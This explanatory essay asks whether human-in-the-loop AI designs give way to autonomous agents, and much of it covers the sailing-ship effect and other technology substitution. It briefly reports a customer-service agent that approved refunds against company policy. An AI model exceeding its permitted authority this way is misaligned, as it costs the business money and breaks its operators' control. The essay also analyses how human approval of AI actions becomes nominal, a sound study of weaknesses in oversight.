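# Do human-in-the-loop designs get abandoned once autonomous alternatives mature?

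## What is a human-in-the-loop design, and what counts as abandoning it?

In a human-in-the-loop design, an automated system cannot complete an action until a person has acted or approved it. Many AI products work this way. For example, a language model drafts an email and an office worker sends it, or a coding assistant proposes a command and a programmer allows it to run. The same models increasingly work with far less help, carrying out long tasks and reporting at the end. Whether human-in-the-loop versions will last once the autonomous ones work well depends a good deal on what "last" means. The question matters to companies deciding what to build and to lawmakers who count on human oversight as a safeguard.

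### The basic terms

In a human-on-the-loop design, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can step in. If that person walks away, the system carries on, whereas a human-in-the-loop system would stop and wait. If nobody takes part while the system runs, the human is out of the loop.

A copilot is an AI assistant that suggests or drafts while a person does the task and makes the decisions. *The Rise of the AI Co-Pilot*, an essay on lessons from aviation, explains that the pilot makes the critical decisions, carries the final responsibility, and can hand tasks to the copilot or take them back. An agent is an AI system that plans and carries out many steps towards a goal set by a person, without the person directing each step. Who can stop an agent depends on how its developer built it.

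An agent can therefore have a human in the loop, if the developer makes it ask before it acts. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) treats autonomy as a design decision, separate from how capable the system is, and ranks agents by the role left to the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. Copilots belong at the operator end. An approver hears from the agent only when it is stuck or about to do something consequential, and an observer can only read the logs and press an emergency off-switch. (*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces such scales to a ten-level one that Sheridan and Verplank drew up for remotely operated undersea vehicles.) If Feng and colleagues are right, a better model does not by itself remove people from the loop, because someone still has to choose to build or buy a version that leaves them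 out.

Vendors' labels follow the distinction fairly well. In *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent Systems*, Weber (2026) compared 22 systems and found that products sold as copilots typically perform one step at a time inside an existing program, where the user can confirm or undo the result. The coding agents in the survey have no fixed limit on model calls per task, and the user controls only the final result. Weber classified the systems alone and relied heavily on vendors' own documentation, so the pattern is tentative. Usage elsewhere is looser, and Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) notes in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) that there is no agreed definition of an agent.

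### Where the phrase comes from

The term "human in the loop" dates back to at least 1965, when a review of artificial intelligence for NASA sorted control systems into those with a human in the loop and those without (DiNapoli, 2026, *The End of the Loop*). Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, distinguish three traditions that have since merged. In one, aviation, the human is an operator who has to prevent unintended harm. In another, weapons policy, the human authorises a consequential act. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), for example, defined human-in-the-loop weapons as robots that select targets and deliver force only on a human command.

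In machine learning, the phrase took on almost the reverse meaning. *Human-in-the-loop or AI-in-the-loop?* (2024) describes systems in which the human typically labels examples or supplies knowledge while the software controls the decision process. Cheng and Cheng (2026), in *A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows*, apply that sense to agents. They use "human-in-the-loop" for a system that the AI drives, with people stepping in selectively, and "AI-in-the-loop" for one in which a person keeps the final decision. A company that says it is "keeping humans in the loop" could mean either arrangement.

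### One task, four designs

Suppose a shop uses an AI assistant to handle refunds, and a customer writes in about a broken kettle. The shop could set up the assistant in any of these ways.

| Design | Who decides | Who pays the money out | Who can stop the payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft: the assistant writes a reply and suggests an amount, and a clerk sends it | Clerk | Clerk | Clerk, by not sending |
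| Approval: the assistant prepares the refund and waits for a clerk | Clerk, on the assistant's proposal | Assistant | Clerk, by refusing |
| Exceptions: the assistant pays routine claims and refers the rest | Assistant for routine claims, clerk for the others | Assistant | Clerk for referred claims; for routine ones, only somebody watching live |
| Audit: the assistant pays every claim it accepts, and an auditor checks a sample later | Assistant | Assistant | Nobody in time for that payment; a manager can switch the assistant off for later ones |

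The draft design is a copilot. The approval design also keeps the clerk in the loop, through per-action approval, which means a person must approve each action, or each action of a given kind, before it happens. But the clerk's job has already shrunk from composing answers to judging them.

In the exceptions design, whether a person reviews a claim depends on the rule that sorts the claims. If the shop refers every refund above £100, the clerk is in the loop for those claims but has no part in a £30 one, unless someone is watching the payments go out. A fraudulent claim that the assistant classifies as routine never reaches a person. IMDA describes a very similar range of designs, from a human who reviews every action to one who only observes, and gives payments above a set amount as an example of a step that still needs approval.

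Under the audit design, people find mistakes after the money has gone. The news site Digital Today reported one such mistake, described by the IBM executive Suja Viswesan, in which a customer-service agent approved refunds against company policy.

People can disagree about whether a human is in the loop even in a simple case like this one, because they define the loop differently. The manager who set the £100 limit made a decision that governs every refund. DiNapoli makes the same point with adaptive cruise control. The driver is in the loop if the task is driving the car, but on the loop if the task is keeping a distance from the vehicle ahead. *Principles into Practice* gives the example of an air-to-air missile, which a pilot chooses to launch and which then steers itself to the target. Specifying the action first resolves the disagreement. For the shop, the action is a single refund,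 so the manager's limit counts as a rule about refunds and not as approval of any of them.

### Three ways a loop can end

A company can remove the person from the loop. The shop does this if it moves from the approval design to the audit design, because no clerk then sees a refund before the customer has the money.

The design can also stay the same on paper while the approval becomes nominal, meaning that the person giving it lacks the time, knowledge or attention to judge what they approve. DiNapoli objects that the phrase "human in the loop" sets no minimum for the person's involvement, so an inattentive person counts as much as an attentive one. One of DiNapoli's examples is the US Army's C-RAM system, which shoots down incoming rockets and mortar rounds. An operator certifies each target, but has so little time that some critics consider the human already out of the loop. Approval can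 become nominal in slower work too, through automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's output even when it is wrong) and fatigue from answering repeated prompts.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approved 97% of requests for permission to run an action. That figure proves little alone, since most of the requests were probably harmless. In a controlled test, 1,053 paid testers each met one clearly dangerous command among ordinary requests, and 143 of them (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more earlier prompts. The testers were not working on their own projects and may have cared less than an owner would, and Anthropic published the result to justify dropping the prompts as a default. Still, it is hard to say a check works when it misses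 about six in seven dangerous commands. The users who approved 97% of action requests rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code proposed, so the problem seems to be the stream of small approvals more than a general unwillingness to say no.

The person can also move from approving single actions to supervising many systems. For example, a clerk who used to approve refunds might now watch ten automated assistants on a dashboard, read a sample of their decisions, and halt any assistant whose payouts suddenly jump. General Terrence O'Shaughnessy, then head of the US military's Northern Command, told a Senate committee in 2020 that its systems had to move from "human in the loop" to "human on the loop" to act fast enough, with people still making the ethically important decisions.

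The boundaries are not always clear in practice. A person with too many systems to follow supervises them in name only, and Human Rights Watch classifies on-the-loop weapons as fully autonomous when supervision is very limited.

### Why a forecast has to say which one it means

Suppose someone forecasts in 2026 that most retailers will have abandoned human-in-the-loop refunds by 2030. In 2030, one retailer still has a clerk approve every refund, at 400 an hour, or nine seconds each. Another has no approvals, but a former clerk supervises thirty AI assistants and has full authority to halt them. A person who expected full autonomy will count both retailers as abandonment, since no one is really deciding on individual refunds, while a person who expected lasting human control will point out that both still employ someone with the power to say no. The two can agree on all the facts and still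 disagree about whether the forecast was right.

In August 2026, Anthropic began starting new Claude Code sessions on several subscription plans in a mode where an automated check, instead of the user, reviews each action by default. The user still sets the task and can turn approvals back on, and the software goes back to asking the user if the check blocks the agent too often. Anthropic has therefore abandoned human approval of each action as the default on those plans, but it hasn't removed the human from the loop.

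### What to measure

Four quantities turn the argument into something an observer can check.

The simplest measure is the share of actions that a person approves beforehand, such as the share of paid refunds that a person approved first. Counting by value as well as by number is useful because a shop that refers only large claims to a person might have 5% of its refunds approved this way, but half of the money.

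The number of systems per supervisor shows how thinly a company has spread its supervisors, provided the speed of the systems is also known. A clerk watching thirty automated assistants that each pay 120 refunds an hour has one second per refund, so the clerk can only check samples and respond to alarms.

The rate of overruling is the share of proposed actions that a person rejects or changes. IMDA recommends tracking it together with response times, and treats a low rate or very quick answers as possible signs of rubber-stamping. But an excellent assistant also produces a low rate. If clerks overrule 1% of refunds, the assistant may be wrong once in a hundred times with the clerks catching every error, or wrong ten times in a hundred with the clerks catching one. Testers can tell these cases apart by planting a known number of errors, as in the Claude Code test, and counting how many the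 reviewers find. How often people interrupt a running agent is ambiguous in the same way. Among Anthropic's staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per Claude Code session between August and December, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The staff may have had less to correct, looked less closely, or both.

Finally, the human must be able to stop the system, which requires authority, a working control and enough time. An off-switch can't reverse a refund that has already reached the customer's bank. One workable test is the share of actions that supervisors could still cancel when they first see them. A shop can easily raise that share by holding each payment for an hour.

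These numbers change in different ways depending on how the design ends. If a company removes the person, prior approval falls to zero, and so does the chance of stopping an action in time. If approval becomes nominal, the approval figure stays near 100% while reviewers miss most planted errors. If people move up to supervision, prior approval falls and each supervisor oversees more systems, but somebody can still intervene before the harm is done.

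### The human-operated design as an old technology

Economists and historians of technology have long argued over a more general version of this question. An incumbent technology is the established way of doing a job when a new way appears, and substitution happens when the new technology replaces the incumbent across a market. Technologies are often described as improving along an S-shaped curve. Progress is slow while a technology's makers solve the basic problems, then rapid, then levels off as the technology nears its limits. In this account, a new technology starts out worse than the incumbent and overtakes it while the incumbent's curve is flattening. The incumbent may also become part of a hybrid, a product that combines parts of both technologies, as the exceptions design does. Or it may remain in use only where it still has an advantage, such as for large or disputed refunds.

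Here the incumbent technology is the copilot, an assistant that a person controls, and the newcomer is the agent. If old technologies tend to improve faster when a new one threatens them, copilots may remain in use for a long time, and a forecast that compares future agents with current copilots will predict substitution too early. The analogy is weak in one respect, because a copilot and an agent often run on the same model, so an advance in the model improves both. The claim that threatened technologies improve faster, which is named after the case of the sailing ship, is also disputed.

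## Did sailing ships improve because steamships threatened them?

Writers on innovation use the term "sailing-ship effect" for the supposed tendency of a technology to improve faster when a new one threatens it. In the usual account, shipbuilders changed sailing ships slowly for centuries, then improved them quickly once steamships appeared, which kept sailing ships in commercial use for decades. Historians and economists disagree about whether this happened.

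### How the claim began

In *Inventing the Ship* (1935), S. C. Gilfillan described the "noble flowering" of the sailing ship just before steam replaced it, and thought the steamer was partly responsible. W. H. Ward, who named the effect in a physicists' bulletin in 1967, went much further, claiming that sailing ships improved more in the fifty years after the steamship arrived than in the previous three hundred.

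The timing seemed to fit. The economist Hatton, in a study of voyages to colonial Australia, credits a 1956 article by Graham with showing that the sailing ship had its greatest days between 1850 and 1875 and that steam did not eclipse it until the 1880s. Writers on innovation then repeated for decades the claim that the threat from steam made sailing ships improve. Howells (2002), in *The Response of Old Technology Incumbents to Technological Competition*, lists Rosenberg, Rothwell and Zegveld, Foster, and Utterback among them, and Coccia (2019), in *Killer Technologies*, still presents the claim as fact. Even De Liso, Arima and Filatrella (2021), who defend the effect, write in *The “sailing-ship effect” as a technological principle* that people seem to have taken it for granted instead of defining and investigating it.

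### When did steam become a threat?

The claim that sailing ships improved because of steamships is true only if they improved faster after steam became a threat and builders made the improvements in response to it. Much of the dispute is about when the threat began.

*Predicting one type of technological motion?* (Filatrella and De Liso, 2019) dates the first steamships to the 1820s. Those ships burned a lot of coal. *From Sail to Steam* (Galofré-Vilà, Bogart and Álvarez-Palau, 2025) notes that steamships were cost-efficient only on short journeys before 1850. According to *Leader-follower dynamics in real historical time* (Damásio and Mendonça, 2022), steam worked first on rivers and lakes, then in ferries and tugs, and then in passenger and mail services. British engineers had settled on an iron hull with a screw propeller by the 1850s, and by the early 1860s steamers could carry freight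 over longer distances.

The clippers (fast sailing ships built around the middle of the century) could be a response to steam if the early date is right, but they came too soon if the late one is. A defender of the effect can reply that shipowners may act on a distant threat, which Filatrella and De Liso's definition allows, since it requires only that the new technology be "potentially" superior. But the defender then needs evidence that builders had steam in mind, because a builder who never thought about steamers would still have wanted to outsail other sailing ships.

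Steam also reached some routes long before others, which allows a rough test of the claim. If the threat drove the improvement, sailing ships should have improved most where steamers were already taking cargo. Hatton finds that larger and clipper-style ships shortened the voyage to Australia, partly because they were faster and partly because they could make better use of the great circle route, the shortest path over the globe. Very long routes were among the last that sailing ships lost to steam, so ordinary competition between sailing ships explains improvement there at least as well as a response to steam does. Builders could have worried about steam in general, though, so this is only modest evidence against the claim.

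### The case against the effect

Howells re-examined two cases that others had treated as model examples of the effect and found it in neither. Howells also looked briefly at two more cases, with similar results, and concluded that the effect is probably rare, if it occurs at all. For ships, Howells argued that sail and steam served different markets in the 1860s and 1870s, so competition among sailing-ship firms could explain the improvements. Any old technology that improves while a new one spreads will look as if it is responding to the new one, which makes the mistake easy.

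*The “sailing ship effect”* (Mendonça, 2013) re-examined the original case using quantitative evidence and a systematic review of maritime history. It found that the merchant sailing ship modernised before the steamship became an effective competitor. If the dates are right, competition from steamships could not have caused that modernisation, and Ward's version of the story is wrong.

Evidence on sailing speed supports the view that ships began improving early. *Speed Under Sail, 1750-1830* (Kelly and Ó Gráda, 2017) uses daily logbook records of position and wind to compare ships from different decades in the same strength of wind, which voyage times alone don't allow. In a moderate breeze, the average speed of British East India Company ships rose from 3.4 knots in 1750 to 4.4 knots by the end of the 1820s, and in a fresh breeze from 4.5 to 5.9. Royal Navy ships improved slightly less,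 and in light winds there was hardly any gain.

Kelly and Ó Gráda attribute most of the improvement to better sails and rigging and to stronger hulls, which could carry more sail in a strong wind without taking on water or blowing over. The East India Company's surveyor, Gabriel Snodgrass, doubled the thickness of the planking, added iron brackets and diagonal bracing, and introduced ships with a single flush deck. Steam played no part in his changes or in the navy's decision to adopt them after 1803, when a wartime timber shortage forced it to build with shorter planks.

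The 2017 paper describes a steady rise in speed and rejects the common view that copper plating on hulls caused a jump in the 1780s, because smoother hulls should have helped most in light winds. A later summary, *Speed under sail during the early Industrial Revolution* (Kelly and Ó Gráda, 2018), does attribute a jump in that decade to copper, followed by gains from iron joints and bolts after 1790. Either way, British ships were getting faster decades before steamers competed with them at sea.

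Ward's picture of three static centuries fits some other fleets better. Dutch East India Company voyages between the Netherlands and Asia became only about 10% shorter between 1595 and 1795. Kelly and Ó Gráda also point out that North Atlantic merchants had to keep costs down, so they sensibly used ships much worse than the best available, while the navy and the East India Company spent freely on better ones. Steam might therefore have had a weaker effect, pushing ordinary merchants to adopt improvements that richer owners had already paid for, even if it prompted few new inventions.

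### Looking for influence in the statistics

Damásio and Mendonça tried to measure how much sail and steam influenced each other. They calculated the average size of sailing ships and steamers from British records, which give the number and total tonnage of each in the merchant fleet every year. Larger ships carry cargo more cheaply per ton, so Damásio and Mendonça treat growth in average tonnage as a sign of useful technical progress. *Modeling insurgent-incumbent dynamics* (2018) covers 1814 to 1865, and their 2022 paper covers 1865 to 1914.

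Their first method is linear. It predicts this year's growth in the average sailing ship from last year's figures:

sail growth = a + b × (last year's sail growth) + c × (last year's steam growth) + d × (last year's economic growth) + error

If c is zero, knowing how steamers grew last year does not improve the prediction for sailing ships. A matching equation tests whether sail helps predict steam. Statisticians call this a test of Granger causality, but it tests only prediction, and a falling barometer can help predict a storm without causing it.

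The linear test finds no significant link in either period. A p-value is the chance of seeing a link at least as strong as the measured one if there were really none, and researchers usually call a result significant only if its p-value is below 0.05. The p-values for the two directions are 0.94 and 0.59 for 1814 to 1865, and 0.47 and 0.61 for 1865 to 1914. In the later period, the estimate of c is about −0.05, so ten extra percentage points of growth in the average steamer went with about half a point less growth in the average sailing ship the next year, but the margin of error is far too wide to distinguish this from zero.

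A linear test can miss some real relationships. Suppose ordinary years for steam had no effect on sail, but a large jump in steamer size led to either a very good or a very bad year for sailing ships. The good and bad years would cancel out on average, and the test would show no relationship.

Damásio and Mendonça therefore tried a second method, a Markov chain, which deals in states and the chances of moving between them. They sorted the years into five equal groups for each series, from very slow growth to very fast growth. They then counted how often each state of sail followed each state of steam. For example, if steamers grew very fast in ten different years and sailing ships grew very fast in four of the years that came next, the estimated chance is 40%. They made similar counts from sail's own previous state and from the state of the economy, and combined the three estimates:

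chance of a given state for sail ∝ Φ(w₀ + w₁ × estimate from sail + w₂ × estimate from steam + w₃ × estimate from the economy)

Φ is a standard curve that turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and ∝ means that the model rescales the results so that the chances of the five states add up to 100%. The weights are the values that best fit the historical record. If w₂ is close to zero, steam's past adds almost nothing to the prediction.

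| Period | Influence tested | Weight | Standard error | Significant at 5%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1814–1865 | Steam on sail | 7.94 | 4.98 | No |
| 1814–1865 | Sail on steam | 10.28 | 4.71 | Yes |
| 1865–1914 | Steam on sail | 5.47 | 1.96 | Yes |
| 1865–1914 | Sail on steam | 7.07 | 4.03 | No |

The standard error is the typical size of the random error in an estimate, and a weight about twice as large as its standard error counts as significant. Damásio and Mendonça conclude that sail led at first and that steamship builders benefited from progress in sailing ships. They find that after 1865 steam led and sail followed, which is the closest result in their work to a sailing-ship effect.

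The table doesn't really establish that the lead changed hands, because its results are much less firm than the word "significant" suggests. The weight of steam on sail is larger in the early period than in the later one, and fails the significance test only because the estimate is so imprecise. Steam may therefore have influenced sail before 1865 even though the model did not detect it. Likewise, the later weight of sail on steam would pass the looser 10% test that Damásio and Mendonça also reported for the earlier period.

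There are also only fifty years of records, or about two for each of the 25 pairings of a steam state with the sail state that followed. The method uses the same years to estimate the probabilities and to test how well they predict. With so few observations, this can make two unrelated series look connected.

Finally, w₂ does not show whether steam sped up or slowed sail's growth. A large w₂ means that steam's past helps to predict sail's growth. The sailing-ship effect requires sail to grow faster after fast years for steam, but w₂ could also be large if sail grew more slowly after those years.

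### Other reasons for sail to follow steam

Even if the result for 1865 to 1914 is real and bigger steamers did lead to bigger sailing ships, sailing-ship builders may not have been responding to a threat.

New hull materials are one alternative explanation. Damásio and Mendonça themselves note that both kinds of ship grew because of new materials and framing methods that suited either. If steamship builders usually used these first, sailing ships would have grown a little later than steamships, which would match the model's result. The old technology would then have benefited from the new one even if steamers had never taken any cargo from sailing ships.

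Average tonnage can also rise without anyone building a bigger ship. A fleet of 100 coastal sailing ships of 100 tons each and 100 ocean-going ones of 500 tons each averages 300 tons. If steamers take over part of the coastal trade and owners scrap half of the small ships, the average rises to 367 tons. Steamers did take over the short routes first, so this probably explains some of the growth, though we can't tell how much from fleet averages alone.

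Tonnage is a rough measure in other ways too. Kelly and Ó Gráda found that larger ships did not sail faster in the period they studied. In a thesis based on richer measurements, Cannon finds that hull shape drove performance, and that East Indiamen, which historians often treat as obsolete, could match the speed of some ships of the 1850s. Cannon also finds that the average windjammer, the big sailing cargo ship of the late nineteenth century, carried more than a clipper and sailed better into the wind. A historian who measures speed may therefore date the main improvement earlier than one who measures capacity.

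Research on steamships may have helped sailing ships as well. Physics Today's *clippers yachts and the false promise of the wave line* describes how the cost of coal encouraged builders to study hull resistance. John Scott Russell built and tested more than 100 hulls, from three-foot models to ships 200 feet long, looking for a shape that would make no bow wave. Steam tugs helped more directly. According to Shipping Wonders of the World, a 1930s magazine series, a sailing ship could not find profitable work if it lost days at either end of a voyage, and a tug saved it those days.

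Some owners clearly did adapt deliberately to competition from steam, although not always by making better ships. In the last quarter of the century they gave up studding sails, the extra sails that a ship set in fair weather. Steamers had taken the cargoes that needed speed, so smaller crews and less damage to the rigging had become worth more than a fast passage. The change made the ships slower but cheaper to run.

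### The reply from defenders of the effect

De Liso, Arima and Filatrella (2023), in *Is the “sailing-ship effect” misnamed?*, reach the opposite conclusion from Mendonça. They say their new statistical analysis of the contest between sail and steam, which they describe as lasting about sixty years, confirms the effect in the original case. They consider the large advances in sail during those years unexpected and attribute them to the contest.

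The finding by De Liso and colleagues shows that the question is still open, but their own definition of the sailing ship effect sets a demanding standard. Their 2021 paper defines it as improvements that people "intentionally sought" as the new technology emerged. A statistical link, however strong, can show only that sail improved when steam did or soon afterwards. To establish intention, a historian would need something like a letter from an owner who orders a larger hull because steamers have taken the tea trade, and enough such letters to show that they were typical.

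De Liso and Filatrella have also built mathematical models showing that the effect could occur under certain assumptions, which few critics would deny. The idea still has supporters, though De Liso concedes in *Technological Paradigms, Sailing-Ship Effect, Presumptive Anomaly* (2026) that its audience is niche.

Ward's version is very hard to defend. British ships, the main case, had improved a great deal before steam was a serious rival on the oceans, so the contrast between fifty years of rapid improvement and three hundred years of very little is wrong for them. Gilfillan's more careful claim, that steam was partly responsible, may well be true. But much of steam's effect could have come through iron hulls, tugs and research, without anyone trying to save the sailing ship.

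### Sail lost anyway

Steamships still replaced sailing ships. Using records of nearly 70,000 voyages to Barcelona between 1795 and 1915, Galofré-Vilà and colleagues estimate that steam cut journey times by 61 to 70%. Sailing ships kept some low-value bulk cargoes, such as grain and guano, and some very long routes. Builders were still launching huge steel sailing ships around 1900, although these were difficult to handle in storms. According to Shipping Wonders of the World, sail almost totally disappeared after the First World War, faster than anyone had foreseen. The fighting had sunk many of the remaining ships, and the Panama Canal had changed the routes, as the Suez Canal had in 1869.

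Even a forecaster who fully accepts the sailing-ship effect should expect it to delay the replacement of copilots, not prevent it. The length of the delay can't be inferred from ships, because they stay in service for decades, while companies can replace software much faster.

The history of ship hulls may be a better guide. Iron and steel allowed both sailing ships and steamships to grow, and sailing ships were largest when steamships had nearly replaced them. Similarly, a better AI model improves both copilots and agents, so rapid improvement in copilots in 2026 would be very weak evidence of how long people will keep using them.

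## When does an old technology hold out against a better one?

Steamships took decades to replace sailing ships. Other new technologies have taken over within a year or two, and some never have. Research on these contests describes four ways an old technology can hold out. Its makers can deliberately improve it, borrow from the new technology, combine the two in a hybrid, or retreat to the uses for which the old technology is still the better choice.

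Much of the evidence comes from the carburettor, the device that mixed fuel with air in most petrol cars until the 1980s. It uses the suction of incoming air to draw in fuel. Electronic fuel injection, which replaced it, uses a small computer to calculate how much fuel to spray in.

### Improving the old technology on purpose

De Liso and colleagues use "sailing-ship effect" in a strict sense, to mean the deliberate improvement of an old technology in response to a new one. Carburettors are a clearer case of this than ships. After fuel injection appeared, some manufacturers concentrated on making better carburettors. INSEAD Knowledge's *Technology Counter-Offensive! Fight Back Against Disruption*, an article on research covering 1978 to 1992, reports that these companies improved performance faster than they had before the threat. But US rules on emissions and fuel economy also tightened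 during those years, which gave the companies a reason to improve their carburettors even without a rival technology.

How long a company can keep this up depends on how much improvement is physically possible. *Predicting one type of technological motion?* models two firms, one with an old technology and one with a new one, that spend money on research to win customers from each other. Each technology improves by this rule:

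next period's performance = P + R × γ × exp(−M / (M − P))

P is current performance, R is research spending, γ is how efficiently the firm turns spending into performance, and M is the best performance the technology can reach. The exponential term shrinks as P approaches M. It is about 0.37 for a technology far below its limit, 0.14 for one halfway there, and 0.00005 for one at 90% of its limit. At 90%, a pound of research buys about one eight-thousandth of the improvement it bought at the start. A firm in the model stops spending once research no longer pays for itself.

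In this model, the new technology still overtakes the old one, but later and at a higher level of performance than if the old firm had done nothing. The result depends on the formula, which Filatrella and De Liso chose because it imitates diminishing returns, so it can't predict how long a real technology will last. It does suggest that an incumbent near its limit gains very little time by trying harder.

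Car engines provide a more recent test. Sick, Nienaber and colleagues (2016), in *The legend about sailing ship effects*, counted 62,422 inventions patented between 1985 and 2012 for combustion engines, battery cars, hybrids and fuel cells. The combustion engine's share fell from more than 90% of each year's patents to about 60% by 1995, while the share for battery cars rose from under 10% to nearly 40%. The battery-car share then fell back to about 20%, and the combustion share stayed between 60% and 70% until 2008. After that, the battery-car share rose quickly to about half of all new patents.

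Sick and colleagues conclude that a temporary sailing-ship effect took place between 1995 and 2008. The timing fits this conclusion, but California had also adopted a zero-emission vehicle rule in 1990, and other governments followed with emissions limits. A carmaker facing such a limit would work on cleaner engines even if nobody were building battery cars. Sick and colleagues acknowledge that they could not separate the sailing-ship effect from those of regulation and fuel prices, so their patent counts show that research on the old technology revived but do not establish the cause.

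Sick and colleagues are more persuasive on whether holding out makes sense. Howells doubted the effect partly because investing in a technology with no future seemed irrational for a company. They reply that a carmaker already has the factories and suppliers for combustion engines, and its customers have filling stations and mechanics nearby. A small improvement to the engine can therefore easily earn more than a large improvement to a battery car that few people are ready to buy.

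### Borrowing from the new technology

An old technology can also improve because its makers copy from the new one. The management scholar Rita McGrath summarises a 2008 article in which Daniel Snow studied "last gasps", the sudden improvements that threatened technologies often show. His examples include manual typesetting and steel bicycle frames. The usual explanation was that worried managers had invested urgently in the old product, but Snow attributed the pattern to borrowing and to retreat. (His later work on carburettors, with Nathan Furr, gives deliberate effort more credit.)

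An old technology can hold out by borrowing heavily from its rival, as Intel's chips did. In the mid-1980s, MIPS Computer Systems introduced a processor built around a small set of simple instructions, which made it faster than Intel's more complicated designs. Intel answered in 1995 with the P6, which translated the instructions used by its older chips into simpler ones internally. Customers got most of the speed of the new design and could still run their old software. INSEAD Knowledge's *Hybrid Technologies* counts the P6 as a hybrid that outlasted the disruption, since Intel's approach remained standard in personal computers for many years.

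Borrowing from the newer technology doesn't always protect the old one for long. Iron hulls made larger sailing ships possible, but steamships still replaced sailing ships. Intel's customers had a strong reason to stay because switching would have meant replacing their programs, while a merchant who moved cargo from sail to steam had nothing comparable to give up.

### Are hybrids a bridge or a trap?

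A company that builds a hybrid of an old and a new technology may be learning to make the new one, or it may be avoiding the switch. Furr and Snow (2015), in *Intergenerational Hybrids*, tested this among carburettor manufacturers, some of which had built products combining a carburettor with parts of a fuel injection system. They found that the companies that built hybrids used what they learned from fuel injection to improve their existing products, and that those with better hybrids went on to make better fuel injection systems.

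Furr and Snow returned to the same industry in *Technology Counteroffensive Strategies* (2024), which covers 1979 to 1992 and compares extending the old technology, building hybrids and retreating to niches. They found that these strategies improved products, helped many companies survive, and delayed substitution. INSEAD Knowledge puts the delay at only about a year, a slowdown of roughly 25%, during which some 18% of car models kept their carburettors. The delay was worth a lot of money to the manufacturers, but it would make little difference to a forecast of where the technology was heading.

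Companies that kept improving their carburettors ended up selling them to a much smaller group of customers. Those that built hybrids improved their ordinary carburettors more slowly, but their hybrids performed better and they were more likely to survive the switch to fuel injection. So a hybrid can be a very good investment for a company even though the hybrid disappears. Likewise, a software company that does well selling copilots in 2026 may be learning how to sell agents, and its profits are not evidence that copilots will last.

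Hybrids can also prepare customers for the newer technology. INSEAD Knowledge notes that many electric car drivers previously owned a Toyota Prius, which has both a petrol engine and an electric motor. Similarly, an office worker who has spent a year accepting a copilot's drafts may find it easier to let an agent send them.

Mirzadeh Phirouzabadi (2025), in *The hybrid dilemma*, simulated the US car market from 1985 to 2070 to see whether hybrids help or hinder battery cars. The simulation uses the Lotka-Volterra equations, which describe how species that share a habitat affect each other's numbers. In simplified form, the equation for battery cars is:

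growth of battery cars = a × B − b × B² − c × B × H

B measures some activity for battery cars, such as patents or sales, and H measures the same activity for hybrids. The first term is the growth that battery cars would achieve alone, and the second slows that growth as they become common. If c is positive, more hybrids slow the growth of battery cars, and if it is negative, they speed it up.

Hybrids mostly helped battery car technology develop, because the two kinds of car share batteries, motors and control systems. In the market, hybrids usually held battery cars back or made no difference. When Mirzadeh Phirouzabadi removed hybrids from the simulation, battery car sales fell from over 2 million to about 500,000 in 2030, and from over 6 million to about 4.5 million in 2040. But after the mid-2040s, sales rose steeply and ended about 2 million higher than in the version with hybrids.

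The simulation can't reliably predict sales decades ahead, but it does show how both views of hybrids could be right about the same product. The hybrid speeds up the change early on, then takes customers that the new technology would otherwise have won. *Blocking and Bridging* finds that a company has to introduce its hybrid early, whether it wants to help the transition or hinder it. The makers of a late hybrid have little time to learn from it, and by then the new technology may already have the customers.

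### How retreat can look like progress

Adner and Snow (2010), in *Old technology responses to new technology threats*, distinguish "racing", in which a company improves the old technology to try to beat the new one, from "retreat", in which it gives up part of the market and looks for customers who still prefer the old one. They point out that a new technology often reveals differences between customers that had not mattered before. When everyone used pagers, for example, it made no difference that some users worked next to sensitive medical equipment.

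Klein (2009), in *Niche Markets for Obsolete Technologies*, reports that hospitals kept one-way pagers because the low-powered signals worked better around complex equipment and interfered with it less. Vinyl records survived among listeners who preferred the sound. Each product only had to outperform its successor for the people who kept buying it.

Retreat also makes the old technology look better on average, even if nobody has improved it. Suppose a company's clerks use a copilot to answer equal numbers of billing questions and complaints. Customers are satisfied with 90% of the responses to complaints but only 60% of the billing answers, because those take too long to arrive. Average satisfaction is therefore 75%. If the company then gives all the billing questions to an agent, satisfaction with the clerks and their copilot rises to 90%, although they handle complaints exactly as they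 did before.

A manager who saw only the average might conclude that the copilot had greatly improved and was competing well with agents. American steelmakers made a similar mistake, according to McGrath. Small mills that melted scrap took over the cheap end of the market, which left the large integrated mills selling more profitable steel. Their results improved for a while, but then the whole industry went through a severe restructuring. *Threat Rigidity or Threat Action?*, a paper on the carburettor industry, also warns that an old technology's last gasp of improvement can give an incumbent false hope, though it adds that the improvement can sometimes defeat the new technology.

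Comparing results on the same tasks before and after avoids the mistake. The copilot has improved if its results on complaints rise from 90% to 95%, but if only the overall average rises, the company has probably stopped using it where it did badly.

### What surrounds the two technologies

None of these mechanisms explains why some contests end so much sooner than others. Ron Adner and Rahul Kapoor (2016), in *Innovation Ecosystems and the Pace of Substitution*, argue that the answer often lies outside the two competing products. A new technology may work well and still be of little use until other things are ready, as an electric car is without chargers. They call this the emergence challenge. Meanwhile, improvements in the things around the old technology can make it more useful, which they call the extension opportunity. Together, these give four combinations:

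| Bottlenecks around the new technology | Room for improvement around the old one | Expected result | Adner and Kapoor's name for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few | Little | Fast substitution | Creative destruction |
| Few | Much | Gradual substitution, with a long period of coexistence | Robust coexistence |
| Many | Little | Little change at first, then fast substitution | Illusion of resilience |
| Many | Much | The slowest substitution | Robust resilience |

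The third row is most likely to mislead a forecaster. The old technology keeps its market for years, but only because the new one needs something that isn't available yet. Once that becomes available, the old technology has no advantage left and quickly loses its customers. Until then, its sales figures would look much like those of a technology that really was resilient.

Adner and Kapoor tested the framework on lithography, which uses light to print circuit patterns onto chips. A new generation of lithography machine is of little use until it has suitable masks, which carry the pattern, and a light-sensitive coating that can record it. Meanwhile, better masks and coatings can keep older machines competitive. Across ten transitions between 1972 and 2009, the new generation took one to ten years to dominate the market, and sometimes never did.

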